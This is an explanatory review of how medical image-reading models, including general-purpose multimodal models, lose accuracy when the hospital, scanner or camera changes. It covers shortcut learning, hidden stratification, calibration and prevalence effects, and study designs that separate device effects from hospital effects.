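# Predicting where general-purpose multimodal models fail when the hospital, scanner or camera changes

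## What changes when an image-reading model is moved

An image-reading model takes a picture, such as an X-ray, a CT scan or a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns a label, a score or a written answer. Developers build and test these models on images from particular hospitals and devices. At a hospital with different devices and patients, their accuracy often drops, sometimes to the level of guessing. Most of the evidence comes from models made for a single imaging task. Hospitals can now also use general-purpose multimodal models, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, which take images and text and are not made for any one imaging task. It is unclear how much of the older evidence applies to them.

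Suppose a patient with a faint shadow in one lung has a chest X-ray on a Fujifilm machine at one clinic, then another two days later on a General Electric (GE) machine at a second clinic. The shadow has not changed, yet a model labels the first image "pneumonia" and the second "normal". Inconsistent answers on repeat images also occur in practice. *Short-term Reproducibility of Pulmonary Nodule and Mass Detection in Chest Radiographs* compared 121 pairs of chest X-rays. Each pair came from one patient within one week, and expert radiologists saw no change between the two images. Agreement between the two readings of a pair varied across four detection programs and two radiologists.

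Predicting an error like this requires knowing about the model as well as the target site. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* tested 12 programs on the same library of chest X-rays, and the X-ray equipment affected the performance of only some of them.

### From the sensor to the model

An image passes through several steps before a model receives it, and sites can differ at every one. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps in detail for mammography, the X-ray imaging of the breast.

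The first thing that changes is exposure. The materials in the X-ray tube and the voltage across it set the beam's energy, which affects the contrast between tissues. A low dose gives a noisy, grainy image that can hide detail. Sites choose different settings. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected the settings of 498 machines in the United Kingdom and found Siemens machines running at 80% to 150% of the maker's standard dose.

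The detector then turns X-rays into pixel values. Some detectors respond linearly, so doubling the exposure doubles the value, and others respond logarithmically, so each doubling adds the same amount. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on 300 chest X-rays from a Fujifilm machine at one Spanish hospital. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). At a second hospital, the AUROC was 0.098 lower on the same model of Fujifilm machine, 0.189 lower on a Carestream machine and 0.335 lower on a GE machine, where the network did no better than guessing. The Fujifilm and Carestream detectors respond logarithmically and the GE detector linearly, and the researchers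 name this difference as the main obstacle. That is plausible, but the GE machine also applies its own image processing, and the two effects can't be separated using 94 test images from a single linear machine.

Next, the machine corrects for faulty detector elements and uneven sensitivity. This produces a "for processing" image with a far wider range of brightness than the eye can use. The maker's proprietary software then compresses that range, and may sharpen the image or remove noise, to produce the "for presentation" image that radiologists see. Mackenzie and colleagues found between two and seven versions of the workstation software in use for each model of machine, and one screening unit whose Siemens processing settings matched no others in the audit. They also cite a study in which an AI began recalling about four times as many women after a software upgrade whose effect on the images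 was hardly visible to the human eye.

Archives rarely keep unprocessed mammograms for long, so most models have only the processed ones. These are stored in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, with a header that lists the machine and its settings. Testers who want to sort images by header should check the headers first. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, warn that headers in large archives are often incomplete or inconsistent. In CT, the scanner's software can reconstruct the same scan as a softer or a sharper image. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) reports that a classifier used the pixels to distinguish such reconstructions with an AUROC of about 0.95, while the header field meant to record the difference held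 identical entries.

Many models cannot read DICOM files, so someone has to convert them. A 16-bit file can hold 65,536 grey levels and an ordinary JPEG only 256, so the person converting the file, or a default setting, determines which part of the range is kept. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this choice can affect performance. A breast-density classifier trained on one maker's mammograms had an AUROC of 0.52 on another maker's when the images kept their full brightness range. The AUROC rose to 0.80 when the range was cut to the display window, the band of values meant for viewing, and to 0.89 with a learned brightness correction. All three tests used mammograms of the same women from the same machine. Part of the problem is that X-ray pixel values, unlike CT values, follow no universal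 standard.

Conversion can also be nearly harmless. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* tested a tuberculosis program on both the original X-ray files and smartphone photographs of the printed films. The AUROC was 0.951 on the files and 0.937 on the photographs. Some of the paper's authors work for the software's maker. The effect of file conversion is therefore worth testing for each model.

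The last step is resizing. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues shrank their X-rays to 512 × 512 pixels, a common size. For an image 2,560 pixels across, that leaves one pixel for every 25, and a hairline fracture or a speck of calcium may disappear. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider may resize the image again without the hospital knowing.

### Four kinds of shift

All of these differences belong to one kind of change, and a move brings others. Write x for an image and y for its label, for example "cancer" or "no cancer". The joint distribution p(x, y) says how often each combination of image and label occurs at a site. It splits in two ways:

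p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

A diagnostic model tries to estimate p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an image x. It may fail when the distribution at the source site, pₛ(x, y), differs from the one at the target site, pₜ(x, y). To distinguish changes that otherwise look alike, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds a third variable, z, for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly.

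- **Acquisition shift:** pₛ(x | z) ≠ pₜ(x | z). The same body gives a different image, because of the scanner, its settings or its software.
- **Population shift:** pₛ(z) ≠ pₜ(z). The people differ, for instance in age, sex or ethnicity.
- **Prevalence shift:** pₛ(y) ≠ pₜ(y). The condition is more or less common.
- **Change in labelling:** pₛ(y | x) ≠ pₜ(y | x). The same image would get a different label, because the sites use different grading scales or because one employs senior radiologists and the other trainees.

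Castro and colleagues also describe how a disease can take a different form in the body from one place to another. In practice, this difference comes with a change in patients.

Which of these shifts to expect depends partly on where the labels come from. Editing an image would not change a biopsy result, so the disease is the cause and the image is the effect, and prevalence shift is the natural concern. A label that a radiologist assigns by eye depends on the image, so the shift to look for is a change in labelling. Labels taken from written reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

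A common simplification treats a new scanner as covariate shift, in which p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays put. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) files scanner differences under this heading. The assumption is convenient, because a good enough model of p(y | x) would then remain correct wherever its training images covered the new ones. But it can fail. If the label depends only on the anatomy, then

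p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z) p(z | x), summed over all z, where p(z | x) is proportional to p(x | z) p(z).

The scanner term p(x | z) is part of what the model estimates. Lu and colleagues saw this in practice on mammograms from a third manufacturer, where low-density tissue appeared brighter than on the training machine. The same grey value then represents different tissue on the two machines, so a rule learned on the training machine misreads the new images.

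Moving a model between hospitals usually mixes the four kinds of change, because each hospital buys its own machines, serves its own district and has its own reporting habits. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, for example, the four participating centres each had a different set of X-ray machines, so comparing centres also means comparing machines. In a skin-image test described in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), the move from clinics in the United States to Australia and New Zealand changed the capture device, demographics, disease prevalence and season together.

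In *Pulmonary abnormality screening on chest x-rays from different machine specifications*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of several kinds of shift at once. They trained a model on chest X-rays of patients with symptoms at a lung hospital in Vietnam, where 79% of the test images were abnormal. One of their outside test sets came from check-ups of people without symptoms in Indonesia, taken on an older type of detector, and 23% of those images were abnormal. The AUROC fell from 0.966 on the Vietnamese test set to 0.658 on the Indonesian one. The same radiologist labelled both sets, which rules out a change of annotator, but any of the other three kinds of shift could have contributed to the drop. When the researchers retrained the model with brightness adjustment and artificial variation in contrast, sharpness and noise, it scored 0.944 on the same Indonesian images.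 Since the patients and labels had not changed, most of the loss probably came from differences in image acquisition.

### Three ways of using a model

Developers train a **classifier for the task** by adjusting its weights on labelled images of the condition. The classifier can come to rely on anything in those images that correlates with the label, including a shortcut such as a hospital's marker on the film. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) drew wide attention to chest X-ray failures in models of this type.

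A **linear probe** keeps the weights of the encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and uses local labels to fit only a simple classifier on top. The classifier computes score = w · f(x) + b, where f(x) is the list of features and w and b are the fitted values. The probe can fail because a new device may change the features, or because w may put weight on features that track the device and only happened to correlate with the disease at the source site.

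The user of a **prompted general-purpose model** sends it an image and a question and gets text back, without training it. No small local training set can introduce a shortcut, though the model may have learned one in its original training. The source site for these models is often just the first place where somebody tested them. Providers seldom publish which images the original training included, so it is hard to be sure that a test counts as external validation, which requires data from an institution that supplied none of the development data.

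Prompting also adds failures unrelated to the scanner. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) asked models to tell two kinds of brain tumour apart on MRI. On one type of scan, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model since superseded, changed its diagnosis for 11.1% of patients when the images came in reverse order, and for 3.3% when the question was reworded. Some models answer questions about chest X-rays without using the image, according to *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026). Such a model might look stable across scanners. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) notes that when a model learns from images paired with reports, the text can carry signals specific to one dataset, just as the image can.

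### The basic measures

Lu and colleagues also trained a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from one scanner and tested it on 100 images with pneumonia and 100 without from each of two scanners. The counts below are calculated from their published precision and recall, and are rounded because those figures are averages over five runs.

| Test images | Pneumonia, flagged | Pneumonia, missed | No pneumonia, flagged | No pneumonia, cleared |
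|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner used in training | 74 | 26 | 24 | 76 |
| Second scanner | 97 | 3 | 78 | 22 |
| Second scanner, brightness corrected | 73 | 27 | 30 | 70 |

On the second scanner, sensitivity (the share of positive cases that the model flags) rose from 74% to 97%, but specificity (the share of negative cases that it clears) fell from 76% to 22%. Reporting only sensitivity would hide this drop. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, fell from 75% to just under 60%, where flagging every image would score 50%. The brightness correction recovered most of the loss, but the researchers needed labelled images from the second scanner to fit it.

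These three measures depend on a threshold, the score above which the model flags a case. AUROC does not, because it depends only on how the cases are ranked. If a new scanner raised every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but false alarms would increase. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* set the thresholds of three AI systems on GE images and applied them to Philips images. The systems separated cancers from healthy breasts better on the Philips images, but their false-positive rates rose by 442%, 63% and 436%. The two groups of women were similar in age and breast density, and a similar share had cancer.

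A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often cases are positive. For example, about 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 should be positive. A change in prevalence alone can make a well-calibrated model miscalibrated. Suppose a model is well calibrated at a site where half the patients have the disease, and it gives an image a score of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. The starting odds were even, so the evidence from the image multiplied them by 4. At a site where one patient in ten has the disease, the starting odds are 1 to 9, the same evidence raises them to 4 to 9, and the correct score is 0.31.

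Accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, also change with prevalence. Both are among the measures researchers report most often, according to *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). The classifier on the second scanner was right on about 60% of images when half of them showed pneumonia. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be right on about 26% if only 5% showed pneumonia.

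A prompted model that replies only "yes" or "no" gives the tester just one row of such a table. To compute an AUROC or check calibration, the tester must also get a score from the model, for instance by asking for a probability, and then check whether that score is any good.

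## What happened when imaging models met new hospitals and devices

A model that is poor at recognising a disease can still get a high AUROC on a test set that mixes images from several hospitals, as happened in the 2018 pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. Most of the failures described here date from 2018 to 2020. Later researchers reproduced some of the findings and counted how often accuracy drops at a new site.

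### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this gap was real, since most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Labelling also contributed, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

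The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They measured the AUROC of each on patients who were not in its training data.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

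The networks trained at one hospital scored 0.055 and 0.085 lower when each was tested on images from the other's hospital. Their drops in Indiana were small enough to be due to chance, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the test could have missed a real drop.

The pooled column is stranger because every network scored higher on the two hospitals together than on either one alone. The network trained on both reached 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the separate hospitals' images. With the threshold set to detect at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it correctly ruled out pneumonia in 71% of the other images in the pooled set but only 23% of those from Indiana.

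The likely explanation is that the network could identify where an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. The metal markers that technicians place in the frame to show left and right were strong clues, but removing them would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions on average. They suspect that small differences in capture, processing or compression made this possible.

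The same problem can exist inside one hospital. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the archive stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so the type of machine was correlated with the diagnosis.

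### How much a hospital's identity is worth

A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two hospitals, A and B, each supply 1,000 images. A has 300 positive images (30%) and 700 negative, while B has 20 positive (2%) and 980 negative. A "model" ignores the image and gives every patient at A a score of 0.30 and every patient at B a score of 0.02.

To find its AUROC, draw one positive and one negative image at random.

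- The positive comes from A and the negative from B with probability 300/320 × 980/1,680 = 0.547. The positive then has the higher score.
- Both come from the same hospital with probability (300/320 × 700/1,680) + (20/320 × 980/1,680) = 0.427. The scores tie, and a tie counts as half.
- In the remaining cases the negative has the higher score, which counts as zero.

The AUROC is therefore 0.547 + 0.427/2 = 0.76. In general, if a is the share of all positives that come from hospital A and b is the share of all negatives that come from there,

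AUROC = ½ + (a − b)/2.

This model does not detect disease. It gives every patient at the same hospital the same score, so its AUROC within each hospital is exactly 0.5. But at a threshold of 0.1, its pooled sensitivity is 94% and its pooled specificity is 58%, because it flags every patient at hospital A and none at hospital B.

When Zech and colleagues ranked the patients in their own test images only by the average pneumonia rate of their hospital, the AUROC was 0.861. (Calculating it from the image counts of the full collections gives 0.857.) The network's pooled score of 0.931 should therefore be compared with 0.861, not with the 0.5 expected from chance. By the full-collection counts, about three quarters of the patient pairs behind the pooled score combine patients from different hospitals.

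The researchers then tested this explanation by drawing five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. The AUROCs in the table below are theirs, except those for hospital identity, which are calculated with the formula above.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital identity alone | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana |
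|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network's pooled score rose as the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis. The pooled and Indiana scores were almost the same when the rates were equal, but the Indiana score was always lower when they were unequal. How much the unequal training harmed the network's actual ability is less certain, because the Indiana scores have wide, overlapping margins of error (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest, 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced group).

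Of the three networks trained on the full collections, the one trained on both hospitals scored highest in Indiana, so the study doesn't show that developers should avoid pooling training data. That network's pooled test score was misleading, but computing a separate AUROC for each hospital would have revealed the problem without outside data.

### COVID-19 models trained on mismatched collections

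At Mount Sinai and the NIH, the hospital an image came from partly predicted its label. For many COVID-19 models of 2020, the source predicted the label perfectly, because developers took all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore also predicted the label.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a model of this type to find out what it had learned. Their positive images were 408 X-rays that a public repository had gathered from journal figures and websites. Their negative images came from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used. The network did well on new images from these two sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

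A network trained on the Spanish images also did well on images like those it was trained on and poorly on the other kind. The researchers had expected it to do better, because one research team had published both the positives and the negatives, all from one region. But the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, in a different period, which may have left enough of a difference for the network to learn.

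A drop like this could have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked three. Simpler networks, which might be less prone to learning accidental patterns, showed the same gap, as did a network trained to predict only COVID-19 rather than 15 conditions. The third possible cause was a difference in labelling. Images chosen for journal figures probably show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. The gap persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

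The researchers also edited one positive and one negative X-ray, swapping only the small left-or-right markers between them. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image (about a million-fold increase in the odds) and fell by 5.63 for the positive one (about a 280-fold decrease). In 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the score.

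For testers, the most important finding is that some shortcuts still work at a new hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as old ones. The difference in patient positioning also existed in both the American and the Spanish data. If such a feature correlates with the disease at both sites, a model can use it to pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. External validation can expose a shortcut that fails at the new site, but a good external score is weak evidence that the model has no shortcuts.

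Later work linked part of the problem to how people assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether single image properties, such as sharpness or contrast, could separate the COVID-19 images from the rest. Either property was enough in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither was in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, though a sharpness detector cannot find shortcuts based on markers or posture. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, collecting more images does not reliably prevent shortcut learning, which was a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models.

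### Chest drains and other hidden subgroups

Some shortcuts come from ordinary medical care and exist at almost every hospital. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Many images labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients who have already been treated.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely copied classifier trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain, which is used to treat the condition. The team then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for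 those without. The model therefore performed worse on the patients who most needed it, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later found the same pattern in two public datasets. The model was more confident that a pneumothorax was present when the image showed a drain. This held for both men and women, whether or not the image was labeled as showing a pneumothorax.

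A test at a second hospital might not reveal this problem, because the AUROC will stay high if most of that hospital's labelled cases also have drains. The failure would appear when the hospital used the model in its emergency department, on patients nobody had treated yet. Zech and colleagues had warned about this case, and added that a model with such a shortcut may generalise well and still be of little use.

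Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, where a single label covers several distinct groups and the average score hides poor performance on one of them. Their other examples involve no shortcut. A hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of fractures through the neck of the thigh bone, a less common type. A model that sorted limb X-rays into normal and abnormal had an AUROC of 0.98 on images with metal implants and 0.76 on images with degenerative joint disease. The hip-fracture model's sensitivity would be lower at a new site with a higher proportion of subtle fractures, even if the scanner were identical.

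Researchers can look for such groups in three ways, each of which can miss some. Experts can list and label the groups in advance, but they will miss any they did not think of. They can read through the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but rare groups are easy to overlook. Software can cluster the test images by the network's features. This worked for the drains, which appeared in 84% of the images in one low-error cluster and 17% of those in a high-error one, but it failed to separate the groups in the limb X-rays.

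*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason clustering can miss errors caused by differences between devices. Training encourages a network to discard variation that does not help with its task, so a change in image quality may cause errors without forming a visible cluster. Sorting results by recorded attributes such as age or sex does not help either if nobody recorded the difference.

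Newer models still have this problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose and medically adapted models and found failures confined to particular diagnoses, which the average score had hidden.

### A retinal scanner the system had not seen

Developers can also plan for a change of device. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses near-infrared light to scan the retina in three dimensions. The team worked with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and split the task between two networks.

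The first network turns the raw scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes of tissue, disease or image fault. The researchers trained it on 877 scans from a Topcon device. People had outlined the tissues by hand in about three of every 128 slices. The second network takes only this map as input and recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. Its training set had 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients.

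The system made the wrong referral decision for 5.5% of 997 new patients scanned with the original type of device. The two best retina specialists, working from the same scans, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%.

The Heidelberg Spectralis, a scanner from another manufacturer, produces scans that look very different. The developers had to retrain the first network to recognize each tissue in these scans, but they could keep what the second network had learned about disease, which had taken the most resources to develop. De Fauw and colleagues report that the system maintained its referral accuracy with tissue maps from the new device.

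The test on the new device included 116 patients. An error rate of 5.5% is about six mistakes, and the count could easily have been three or ten by chance. The result supports the design but does not rule out a moderate loss of accuracy. The Spectralis was the second most used device for these examinations at Moorfields, so patients and working habits probably differed less than they would between two hospitals.

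De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to predict the referral directly from the raw scan. Its error rate on the original device was also 5.5%. No test on that device could have shown which design would be easier to adapt to another. Accuracy at the source site is little help in predicting how much work it will take to adapt a model to a new site.

### Eye photographs that got no answer

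A model can also fail by giving no result. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there photograph patients' eyes to check for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and a specialist can take up to ten weeks to read the photographs. Google Health's system identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could return a result within ten minutes.

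In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) followed nurses who used this system in 11 Thai clinics. The developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. Nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The rate seems to have varied widely, as Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports rejection rates in Thailand of between 8% and 39%.

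When the system rejected a photograph, the clinic told the patient to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which could mean lost wages and a long journey. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and some believed that the rejected images showed no disease. Slow internet connections added delays because the system processed the images on remote servers. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review ungradable images along with the patient's records, and clinics no longer referred those patients automatically.

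The threshold was a safety measure and may well have prevented wrong answers, since a model without one would have returned a diagnosis for the same dark and blurred photographs. But rejecting images affects how to read an accuracy figure. If a system rejects 20% of images and is right on 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only 76% of all images. The rejected images may also come mostly from a few badly lit clinics.

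A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, either for eye disease, for poor vision or because the system could not grade their photographs. Its laboratory accuracy therefore held up in real clinics, but anyone planning a screening programme would also need to know how many referrals came from ungradable images alone.

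### How common and how large the drops are

Systematic reviews give a broader picture of how often models fail than famous cases, which people write about because they are striking. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms from 83 studies. Performance was lower on the external data for 70 algorithms (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale for 42 (49%), and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

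The median drop was therefore just under 0.05, and about a fifth of the algorithms lost nothing. If moving a model made no difference, the external score would be lower about half the time by chance, so a lower score in 81% of cases is strong evidence of a real effect. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop, which suggests that failures will be hard to predict from a model's published description.

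*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed CT and MRI studies published from 2022 onwards and found a smaller median drop in AUROC, about 0.03. Only six studies met its criteria, and four of those gave an AUROC for both settings, so the smaller drop is poor evidence that newer models generalize better.

The review also concludes that specificity falls more than sensitivity, with a loss of up to 24 percentage points. That number comes from one model for detecting neck fractures. On older trauma patients, its sensitivity stayed about the same (85% and 86%) while its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. In two of the other studies, specificity was slightly higher on the external data. The fracture result is a useful warning about false alarms, but the four studies disagree, so they do not establish a general rule.

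Most studies of imaging models include no external validation. Suleman and colleagues searched for studies that mentioned external validation or several centres, and still discarded 211 of 318 records because they contained no external validation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) examined 213 studies published between January 2018 and March 2026. Only 18.8% included external validation, and none reported how much performance fell with added noise, lower resolution or a change of site. The classification studies had an average AUROC of 0.960, but it is unknown how well most of these models would perform at another hospital.

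Selective publication could bias the published results in either direction. A team whose model does much worse at a second hospital may decide not to publish, which would make the published drops too small. Suppose 100 teams test their models externally and 40 of them find a drop of 0.10 or more. If half of those 40 don't publish and all the other teams do, 20 of the 80 published studies, or 25%, will report a large drop. That is close to the 24% in the review by Yu and colleagues, although the true rate in this example is 40%. But a researcher who sets out to expose a weakness has a reason to publish a large failure, which would bias the results the other way.

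A model can also do well on an easy external test set and still struggle with ordinary patients. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, mentions one such set, a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples.

Statistical checks for missing studies need each result's size and uncertainty. In the brain-tumour review, only 15 of the 213 studies reported enough data to be pooled, and those results measured how well a model outlines a tumour, not how much performance it loses in a new setting. The 24% is best treated as a rough guide, not as the probability that a particular model will fail at a particular hospital.

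### Signs of each failure in the data

Several of these failures can occur together. A tester can look for most of them in existing results if someone has recorded the hospital, the device and any unanswered images for each case.

| Type of failure | Example | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the hospital as a clue | Pneumonia X-rays from two hospitals | The pooled AUROC is well above the AUROC within each hospital |
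| The label matches the source of the images | COVID-19 X-rays from mismatched collections | All positives come from one source; swapping a marker changes the score |
| The model detects the treatment | Chest drains in pneumothorax | Sensitivity is much lower in untreated patients |
| A shortcut works at both sites | Patient sex or position on X-rays | The external score holds up but falls once positives and negatives are matched on that feature |
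| The model is weak on one subgroup | Subtle hip fractures | The average is high, but misses concentrate in one group |
| The model misreads a new device | OCT scans from a second manufacturer | Errors concentrate on one device, among patients with similar disease |
| The threshold no longer fits | Neck fractures in older patients | Sensitivity is steady while false alarms rise |
| The system gives no answer | Eye photographs taken in poor light | The share of rejected images differs between clinics |

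## Separating the effect of the device from that of the hospital

A lower score at a new hospital is not enough to identify the cause, because machines, patients and labelling usually change together. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, for example, compared four programs on 112,621 mammograms from two UK screening sites, one with Philips machines and the other with GE machines. More images from the same two sites would not show whether a difference in performance between them came from the machines.

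The cause matters because it determines the remedy. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the usual correction for a change in prevalence can badly damage a model's calibration if the images changed instead. Correcting the images does not address a change in prevalence.

### Comparisons that isolate a cause

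To separate the causes, a tester has to change one thing and keep the rest as constant as possible.

| Comparison | Stays the same | Changes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device model at two sites | The device model | Patients, prevalence, labelling, working habits | Software and settings may differ |
| Two devices at one site | The hospital and usually its labelling | The device | The hospital may send different patients to each device |
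| One slide on several scanners | The tissue, its stain and its label | The scanner | Some slides fail to scan |
| One person on several machines | The person | The machine and its settings | Volunteers are few and often healthy |

Rescanning slides and moving people between machines are forms of paired capture, in which two or more devices image the same person, specimen or object and only the capture differs. This gives the cleanest evidence of a device's effect, but it is not always possible. A laboratory can rescan a slide repeatedly, and a repeat MRI scan involves no X-rays, but an extra mammogram or CT scan exposes someone to radiation for no medical benefit.

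Two machines with the same name may still differ. UK mammography systems vary in dose, software and parts such as the paddles that compress the breast, as Mackenzie and colleagues found. Switching to a newer model from the same maker can also affect results more than switching makers. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's screening system on mammograms of 115,973 women from five UK services. Results were much the same on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines, but the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. The two groups contained different women, so the device may not explain the whole gap.

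### An X-ray study that changed the hospital, then the device

Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues trained a COVID-19 network on Fujifilm images from one hospital, then combined two of these comparisons when they tested it. They used an ordered series of four test sets, each with 94 images.

| Step | Intended change | Loss in AUROC | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm at the first hospital to Fujifilm at the second | Institution | 0.098 | 0.045 to 0.154 |
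| Fujifilm to Carestream, both at the second hospital | Image processing | 0.091 | 0.042 to 0.135 |
| Carestream to GE, both at the second hospital | The detector's response function | 0.146 | 0.111 to 0.171 |
| All steps together | | 0.335 | |

Half the images in every set showed COVID-19, and the researchers used the same labelling rules throughout, so prevalence and labelling are unlikely to explain the losses. The losses from the two device steps add up to 0.237, or 71% of the total. The researchers conclude that the device matters more than the hospital.

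When the test images were grouped by the features the network had computed, the groups matched the three makes of machine. Fujifilm images from the two hospitals fell into the same group, while COVID-19 images did not separate from normal ones.

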